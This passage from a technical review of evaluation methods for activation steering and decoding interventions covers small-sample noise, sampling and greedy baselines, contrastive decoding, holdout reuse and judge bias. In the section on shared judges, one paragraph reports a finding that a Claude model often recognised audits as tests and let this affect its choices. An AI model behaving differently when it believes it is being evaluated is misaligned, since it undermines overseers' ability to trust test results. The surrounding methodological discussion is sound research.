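With 50 questions, these leads are too small to trust. If the difference between the two methods' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval for the average lead is about ±0.07, and all eight leads in the table are smaller than that. On Llama-2-13B, the lead changed by 0.07 between templates, from 0.06 for ITI to 0.01 for CAA. The interval for such a change is about ±0.10 if the errors under the two templates are independent. The accuracy differences are also small. On Llama-2-7B,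 ITI got two more questions right than CAA with letters and four fewer with numbers.

The Llama-2-7B scores may also contain errors. The appendix gives ITI's score with numbers as 0.63 instead of 0.68, which would make the reversal larger. But the scores with letters may belong to a different dataset, because they are identical to the corrigibility scores for the unsteered model and all four methods. They also fit badly with the other hallucination results. One of the methods based on principal components has an accuracy of 0.28 on ordinary prompts, yet 0.73 when Ding and colleagues built its vector from only a tenth of the examples. Less data should not help that much, so a copying error seems likely.

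The apparent reversals are therefore poor evidence that relabelling the options changes which method is better, but a test this small could also easily miss a real change. Under the same assumption, narrowing the interval for a lead to ±0.02 would take about 600 questions.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

A decoding rule turns a model's next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same answer. Sampling draws the token at random in proportion to its probability. The temperature T controls how random the draw is:

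probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j

Here z is the model's raw score for a token. If "yes" has probability 0.7 and "no" 0.3 at temperature 1, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.60 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can reverse a ranking. Suppose two methods are tested on yes-or-no questions. Method A gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. Method B gives it 0.95 on 65% of the questions and 0.05 on the rest. Greedy decoding picks the more probable answer, so A scores 70% and B 65%. With sampling at a temperature of 1, A scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, and B scores 63.5%. A makes the right answer more probable on more questions, but by such a small margin that sampling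 often picks the wrong one.

### Variation between questions and between samples

Sampling also makes the score noisier. Let pᵢ be the probability that a method gets question i right on a single try. If the experimenter asks n questions and samples K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

variance = (variance of pᵢ between questions) ÷ n + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ÷ (nK)

The first term reflects which questions happened to be in the test, and the second reflects randomness in the sampled answers. Sampling more answers per question shrinks only the second term.

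For example, take 400 questions, with p at 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half. The average is 60%, the variance between questions is 0.09 and the average sampling variance is 0.15. With one answer per question, the standard error is 2.4 points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 1.6 points, but more answers cannot bring it below 1.5. If someone reruns the same 400 questions with new random seeds, only the sampling variance matters. The standard deviation of their scores will be 1.9 points with one answer per question and 0.6 with ten.

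Error bars from repeated runs on the same questions leave out the variation between questions. They can be small on a benchmark of 50 questions even though another 50 might give a quite different score. Greedy decoding removes the variation between samples, but it doesn't make the 50 questions more representative.

### Strength and temperature in requirement verification

Steering strength can affect how much the answers vary. Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025), in *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, steered Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to decide from a description whether a spacecraft or Moon base design met a given requirement. Without steering, the model answered yes far too often. Since a wrong yes could be dangerous, Darm and colleagues mainly cared about precision, the share of yes answers that are correct. They also measured recall,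 the share of fulfilled requirements for which the model answers yes.

A search over the attention heads, using about 32 validation examples, found three promising sets of one to three heads. Each set was run 20 times at every combination of steering strength and temperature in a grid. At low strengths, the results varied from run to run, and more so at high temperatures. For two of the three sets, the variation disappeared above a certain strength at every temperature tested.

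Recall fell as the intervention's strength rose, because the model became more inclined to say that a requirement was not met. A model that almost always gives the same answer varies little at any temperature, so zero variance here is not a sign of good judgement, and neither is perfect consistency in a paraphrase check.

For the final test, Darm and colleagues used the lowest strength at which the variation had reached zero at every temperature. For the best single head this was 32.4, about 30% above the best strength found in the earlier search. The test had 40 requirements, half of them fulfilled. The last column is calculated from precision and recall and is approximate.

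| Version | Answers per question | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 60% |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 70% |
| Steered, one head | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Steered, one head | 6, majority vote | 1.00 | 0.07 | 54% |

Steering with a majority vote ranks first on precision and last on accuracy. Its perfect precision is based on very few approvals, since a recall of 0.07 means that it approved only one or two of the 20 fulfilled requirements. Darm and colleagues argue, reasonably, that missed approvals do less harm than false ones, but an engineer would still have to check nearly everything by hand.

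The stability didn't fully carry over to new questions either. With one answer per question, precision on the test set was 0.93 ± 0.12 for the single head and 0.78 ± 0.19 for the set of three, although both had reached zero variation in validation. A strength chosen for stability on 32 examples can overfit them, just as one chosen for accuracy can.

### Contrastive decoding and the wrong baseline

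Decoding causes a different problem when a method changes it as a side effect. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined methods that aim to stop models from describing objects that aren't in an image. The best known, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model on the real image and again on a noisy copy. It then combines the raw scores for each token:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the real image − α × score with the noisy image

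The idea is that a model without a clear image guesses from what such pictures usually contain, so subtracting the scores it gives in that case should remove the guesses. Like DoLa, the method also drops tokens whose probability is below a fraction β, often 0.1, of the top token's.

Most of the evidence for these methods came from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Yin and colleagues first used greedy decoding for both VCD and the unmodified model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The table also includes a sham method they designed, which answers yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. Because exactly half of the correct answers are yes, the last two columns can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of yes answers.

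| Questions | Version | Accuracy | Answers yes | Present objects found | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76% | 2% |
| COCO, random objects | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85% | 8% |
| COCO, random objects | sham | 89.6% | 44.2% | 84% | 5% |
| GQA, misleading objects | unmodified | 80.9% | 54.0% | 85% | 23% |
| GQA, misleading objects | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91% | 35% |

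On the COCO questions, VCD raised accuracy even though it made the model report absent objects almost four times as often, an error it is meant to reduce. Accuracy rose because the model had been answering yes too rarely, and VCD made it answer yes more often. On the GQA questions, where the model already answered yes too often, the same shift lowered accuracy.

The bell-curve model for mirrored items can separate this push towards yes from any real improvement. On COCO, sensitivity, the ability to tell present objects from absent ones, fell from about 1.37 to 1.23. On GQA it stayed almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.87. By this estimate, the entire gain on COCO came from the push towards yes. The sham method, which uses no noisy image, gained more than VCD.

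Many papers had reported larger gains by using sampling for the baseline, but with sampling, the cut-off itself can change accuracy. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, which removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly. For this question, the cut-off makes sampling equivalent to greedy decoding, without any effect from the noisy image.

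Yin and colleagues therefore compared full VCD with ordinary sampling plus only the cut-off, on three models and three kinds of GQA question. VCD raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points and the cut-off alone by 1.4, about 70% of the gain. The cut-off's gain was also larger than the average gains of two related methods, 1.2 points for self-introspective decoding (SID) and 0.9 for instruction contrastive decoding. Yin and colleagues say that the cut-off accounts for nearly all the gains, which is true for the related methods but overstated for VCD. The remaining 0.6 points could come from the shift towards answering yes or from a small real benefit.

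A follow-up makes a real benefit from contrastive decoding less likely. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the contrastive adjustment on POPE with one constant for every question and image. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods. They chose the constant on the same 9,000 questions they used to test it, but with only one number to choose and so many questions, luck can hardly explain a gain of 1.4 points.

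They also tested image descriptions, where making a model more likely to answer "yes" can't improve its score. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an object not in the image, so lower is better.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
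| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

SID seems to help on all three models when compared with ordinary sampling, but on none of them when compared with greedy decoding. The test used 500 images, so the 1.8-point gap between SID and greedy decoding on LLaVA could be noise, but the gaps on the newer models are larger. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustment on LLaVA with random numbers of a similar size, the percentage fell from 57.2 to 51.4, so the information from the noisy image was not what helped.

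### Seeds and temperatures in reasoning tests

These effects can be large on mathematics benchmarks with few questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small reasoning models with 20 random seeds each. Two of its benchmarks, the competition problem sets AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 questions.

Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues call these figures standard deviations, but if a model's answers are independent, the standard deviation on 30 questions can't exceed 9.1 points. The largest figures therefore probably describe the gap between high and low runs. Either way, a single run can't support a claim that one model beats another by three points, which is about one question on AIME'24. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

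Several of the models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with extra training by reinforcement learning. On AIME'24, their reported improvements fell entirely within the range of scores that the original model reached with different seeds. Comparing one good run of a new model with one poor run of the original could therefore show a similar improvement even if the training had no effect, though this doesn't prove that it had none.

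Temperature mattered about as much as the seed. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, averaging results over seeds, a model's accuracy changed by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to raise peak scores but make results less stable. Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Moving the same model to different hardware also changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. The papers they reviewed had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and from one to 64 runs, so many of the reported scores were not comparable.

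Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest comparing models at the best temperature for each. This is fairer than using one temperature for all of them, but selecting the highest score also inflates it. Suppose that all 11 temperatures are equally good and that single runs vary with a standard deviation of 6 points. Averages of ten runs then have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the highest of the 11 averages exceeds the true score by about 3 points. An experimenter who tunes the temperature of a new method but leaves the baseline at its default therefore gives the new method an unfair advantage of about 3 points. Scoring fresh runs at the chosen temperature removes this inflation, and using new questions also removes any fit to the 30 problems.

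### Giving the baseline the same decoding and tuning

Every method, including the unmodified model, has decoding settings and a prompt wording. If experimenters try 11 temperatures and five prompt templates for a steering method, they should try the same 55 combinations for the baseline, on the same tuning questions. If a new method includes a cut-off, one of the baselines should be ordinary sampling with only that cut-off added.

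An intervention can change how random the output is, so using the same temperature for every method is not always enough. In VCD's formula with α at 1, if the scores for the noisy image were the same for every token, the new scores would be twice the original ones plus a constant, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Steering can also widen or narrow the gaps between token scores, so two methods that both run at a temperature of 1 may differ mainly in how close they are to greedy decoding.

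Running every method with greedy decoding as well shows whether its lead depends on sampling. If a method beats a sampling baseline but not a greedy one, as happened with SID on image descriptions, users can get the same benefit by lowering the temperature.

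## Risks that remain after the checks

A ranking can stay the same across held-out questions, new benchmarks, mirrored items and reworded prompts and still be wrong. For example, the tests may have been too small to show a reversal, or may all have relied on the same flawed judge.

### Tests too small to show a reversal

When two methods answer the same questions, the gap between their scores depends only on the questions that exactly one of them gets right. If these make up a share D of n questions and the methods are about equally good, the 95% margin on the gap is

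margin ≈ 1.96 × √(D ÷ n)

Suppose method A beat method B on the tuning benchmark, but B is truly 3 points better on the kind of question in a new benchmark. In the table, D is 20%. The last column gives the chance that A still scores at least as high as B on the new benchmark, which would hide the reversal.

| Questions | 95% margin, in points | Chance of missing the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.4 | 38% |
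| 100 | 8.8 | 29% |
| 400 | 4.4 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 2% |

Showing that B's lead isn't noise also takes more questions than seeing B ahead. The experimenter needs about 1,700 questions for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for B's lead excludes zero, and Hundia and colleagues tested each behaviour on 50.

Several small tests are better than one, but only if they would all show the same reversal. If B is truly 3 points better on each of four independent 50-question tests, A will match or beat it on all four only about 2% of the time. If B is better on just one of them, the chance of missing the reversal is still 38%.

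Even thousands of questions may not separate close competitors. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) took the ten leading entries on the public leaderboard of a Kaggle competition on photo quality. They used 8,400 other test examples to check whether the top entry's score differed significantly from each of the other nine. After correcting for running nine tests, they found a significant difference only for the entries in 8th and 9th place.

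A narrow interval can also mislead if it leaves out a source of variation. Yang and colleagues calculated intervals for SteerScope by resampling the concepts, and they note that the intervals do not cover differences between training seeds or additional noise from generating and judging the answers.

It helps to decide in advance how large a reversal would matter, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out one that large. If two methods score the same and disagree on 20% of questions, ruling out a 2-point lead for either one takes about 1,900 questions. With fewer questions, the test is inconclusive and doesn't show that the ranking survived.

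### Held-out sets that turn into tuning sets

Repeatedly changing a method in response to its held-out score can inflate that score far more than the inflation formula predicts. The formula covers picking one setting from a fixed list, but repeated changes can combine many small gains that are due to chance.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show that choosing attributes with the help of a held-out set can inflate the score on that set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same direction and exceeded a minimum strength on both sets. They then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into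 a simple classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out set.

The standard error on 10,000 examples is half a point, so the excess is about 26 standard errors. Choosing the best of any realistic number of fixed settings could not produce an excess that large. Each attribute's correlation with the held-out labels was tiny, but 500 of them had the right sign, and their effects added up. An experimenter does something similar by keeping only the attention heads that look useful on both the tuning and held-out questions, then steering them all.

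### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the experimenter and the held-out data. The experimenter has full access to the training set, or for an intervention, the tuning set. To check a score, they submit it to the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the score on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. Compare the gap between the two with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding random noise to the threshold.
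3. If the gap is smaller, return the training score. The experimenter learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the gap is larger, return the held-out score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Thresholdout adds noise to hide how much any single held-out example contributed to the answer. Dwork and colleagues took this technique from research on protecting people's privacy in databases. Thresholdout prevented overfitting in the random-number experiment, though the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes predicted the label, the experimenter could still find a good classifier.

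In theory, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a later proposal for the same problem, describes that condition as a limitation, because the number of bad hypotheses the earlier method can handle grows only with the square of the set's size.

For steering experiments, the constants in the proof are a bigger obstacle. Suppose an experimenter wants to check 110 settings, have every answer within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, and allow one case of overfitting. The theorem requires about 5.6 million held-out examples. That is a worst-case requirement, and Dwork and colleagues used much looser values in their experiments, which had 10,000 held-out examples. But 400 questions are too few even for those looser values. If a method is 60% accurate, its scores on two separate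 sets of 400 questions will differ by more than 4 points about a quarter of the time, so noise alone would soon use up the overfitting budget.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler rule for competitions, where participants submit entries repeatedly and see their scores. Their algorithm, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best:

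1. Score the new entry on the held-out data.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the step, and make it the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

If the best score so far is 60% and the step is 2 points, an entry that scores 61.4% gets the reply "60%", and one that scores 62.7% gets "62%". Small lucky gains stay hidden, so nobody can build on them. The replies can also show only about 50 improvements between 0% and 100%, which limits how much they can reveal about the held-out answers.

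To show what the Ladder prevents, Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard that reports every score. They submitted random yes-or-no answers many times, kept the submissions that scored at least 50%, and took a majority vote among them. On 4,000 questions, 400 such submissions would raise the score to about 57% without any knowledge of the subject. The worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions double it. The Ladder's error grows very slowly. When Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to the Ladder, the final score was off by no more than expected from picking the best random submission.

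A second version, which needs no fixed step, publishes a score if the new entry beats the old one by more than one standard error of the paired difference. If the two entries disagree on 20% of 400 questions, the new one must lead by at least nine questions. This is a lenient test, roughly equivalent to a 0.15 significance level.

Blum and Hardt recalculated the photo competition with this version of the Ladder, using 1,785 real submissions. In the top ten of the final ranking, only 6th and 8th place swapped. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking with little overfitting. It doesn't show that the Ladder would improve a ranking that overfitting had distorted.

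They suggest that careful researchers may already be using the Ladder without knowing it. Someone who consults a test set only to see whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best learns about as little as they would from the Ladder. This could help explain why Recht and colleagues found such stable rankings after years of work on the same test images.

The Ladder works less well if one participant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A popular benchmark has a similar problem, because every group that tunes on it and publishes its results passes information to the others. Anyone who can download the questions and answers, as with TruthfulQA, can also bypass the Ladder.

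### Private test sets

An organiser can prevent that by keeping the answers private. Kaggle publishes the test inputs but withholds the labels. Its final ranking uses separate data, so tuning on the public ranking does not inflate the final one. In the photo competition, the public ranking used 3,600 examples and the final one used 8,400.

Withholding only the answers protects a language benchmark less well, because participants could answer the questions themselves or have a stronger model do it. To keep the questions private too, the organiser has to run each intervention, which means handling other people's code and giving every method the same model and hardware. A single research group can get most of the benefit by asking a colleague who isn't working on the method to hold the final questions and run the test once.

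Private questions, like any held-out questions, can't reveal benchmark overfitting if they come from the same source as the public ones. They also become less reliable over time, because a group that enters every year and adjusts its method after each result is slowly tuning on them.

### Judges, data and layers that several tests share

Two tests with different questions can still share a judge, and therefore its biases. In SteerScope, GPT-4o-mini rates every answer for concept, relevance and fluency, in English and four other languages. The rating instructions come from AXBENCH, which used the same judge. If GPT-4o-mini rates answers that mention the concept bluntly too highly, a method that produces such answers will get inflated scores in all five languages and on both benchmarks.

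There is some evidence that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives reasonable ratings. In the AXBENCH study, five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as closely as theirs correlated with one another (0.57). But that check covered one model at one layer, so it doesn't show how well the judge rates answers in Korean or Chinese.

A judge can also agree well with people overall and still favour one method. On SteerScope's smaller model, five methods had concept gains between 0.68 and 0.79 in English. If the judge had added 0.1 to every answer from ReFT-r1, the lowest of the five, that method would have risen from 12th place to 10th. A bonus this small would hardly change the judge's correlation with human raters. To check for this bias, the experimenter can repeat the ranking with a judge from another developer, and have people rate the same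 number of answers from each method without knowing which method produced them.

Some of SteerScope's side-effect scores are less exposed to this problem because Yang and colleagues scored general knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness against known answers, and used a different judge for harmful requests.

Every test also depends on the same training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the contrasting responses from which the methods learned and the instructions for Prompt Steering and the two PSR methods. A different model served as judge, so no model rated its own text. But methods that suit DeepSeek's style could still have an advantage in every test, and detecting it would require examples from a second source.

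The ranking can also depend on the amount of training data. The main comparison gave each method 144 labelled examples per concept. With only a few examples, HyperSteer and the mean-difference vector kept a fairly large share of their full effect, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more data to approach their full effect. Someone with a dozen examples therefore can't assume the published order applies.

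SteerScope uses layer 20 for all single-layer methods, the same layer at which earlier work had trained and evaluated HyperSteer, FLAS and S-PSR. This could favour those three because the other methods may do better at a different layer, just as using one learning rate can favour one unlearning method. The size of any advantage is unknown, and translating the prompts can't reveal it because the layer stays the same. It would be fairer to choose each method's layer by the same procedure. For methods that use a mean-difference vector, the discriminability index d′ could narrow down the candidate layers with little compute.

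In any evaluation, the model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found signs that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice it made.

### From choosing answers to writing text

Many steering tests ask the model to choose between prewritten answers, but most users want it to write. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested whether mean-difference vectors could control the topic, sentiment, reading difficulty and toxicity of a model's summaries of chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, built each vector from 100 contrasting samples, and usually scored 250 summaries per setting.

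The table compares steering with prompting on news articles for Llama 1B, a very small model. The prompts and steering vectors are meant to produce more of the chosen topic, a more positive tone, simpler language and more toxic text. Steering worked for all of these except toxicity, which rose only at high steering strengths.

| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
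|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

On sentiment, prompting beats steering at a steering strength of 1 but clearly loses to it at a strength of 2. However, stronger steering also damages the text. When Llama 8B was steered for sentiment, its summaries stayed about as similar to the reference summaries up to a strength of about 1.5, then grew steadily less similar. For toxicity, quality dropped substantially above a strength of 1.

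Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage as steering gets stronger. The model first invents facts that fit the direction of steering, such as good news to support a cheerful tone, and then repeats words associated with that direction. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their text degraded. Prompting had almost no effect on quality, and in larger models it controlled the text about as well as steering did.

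A multiple-choice test can't detect damage to written answers, because the model writes nothing. Tuning an intervention on such a test can therefore select a strength that harms writing, as the TruthfulQA results of Cheng and colleagues suggested. Braun and colleagues show why a ranking could change between the two formats, because a method may rank well at a strength unsuitable for writing. But they ran no multiple-choice tests, so they don't show that the ranking does change.

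It is safer to choose the steering strength on written text, with a limit on how much quality may fall, and to test combinations of methods. In the summaries, steering and prompting together gave the strongest control. On Gemma 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift.

### Choices that nobody reports

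Papers usually state how many layers and strengths were tested, but the real search is often larger. Suppose an experimenter reports 110 combinations of layer and strength, but tried each one with five prompt templates and three rules for extracting the answer from the model's reply. That makes 1,650 combinations. With 400 questions and ρ at 0.8, the limit on the inflation of the winning score rises from 2.8 to 3.7 points. The same limit for a rival method with five tries is 1.3 points.

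Stopping rules can also create a false lead. If two methods are equally good, a single test at the 5% level finds a significant difference 5% of the time. An experimenter who checks after 80, 160, 240, 320 and 400 questions, and stops at the first significant result, will find one about 14% of the time. If the test stops at the second check, the published paper might report only that it had 160 questions. Fixing the number of questions in advance prevents this.

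Discarding low-scoring runs can inflate a score in the same way. In the earlier example of 400 questions with one sampled answer each, scores varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so keeping the best of three runs would add about 1.6 points on average. A crash can be a good reason to discard a run, but the experimenter should define what counts as a failed run before seeing its score, and apply the same rule to every method.

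Readers can judge these risks only if the experimenter reports the whole search:

| Item | What to state | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Every value tried for each setting, including templates and scoring rules, and how the range was chosen | Whether the best value lies at the edge of the range |
| Budget per method | Number of combinations and repeated runs, including discarded ones | Whether one method had more chances to win |
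| All scores | Tuning score of every combination, and each method's answers to the final test questions | The margin on each lead, and the ranking under another selection rule |
| Selection rule | The score and questions used to pick the winner, and how ties were broken | Whether test questions influenced the choice |
| Date of freezing | When the settings became final, and every look at the test questions before and after | Whether the final test was a fresh one |

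SteerScope does well on the second and fourth items. Yang and colleagues list the strengths they tried for each method: one for LoReFT, LoRA and the prompting methods, five for FLAS, and 14 for most others. They also state which questions they used to choose among those strengths. Readers can use this to estimate how much luck could have contributed to the English scores.

The date the settings were frozen is the hardest item to verify. Before the final test, an experimenter can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the settings file, a short code that anyone can later compare with the file. This proves that the settings existed before the test without revealing them early. But an experimenter could publish fingerprints of ten different files and later reveal only the one that performed best, so they also have to report how many fingerprints they published.
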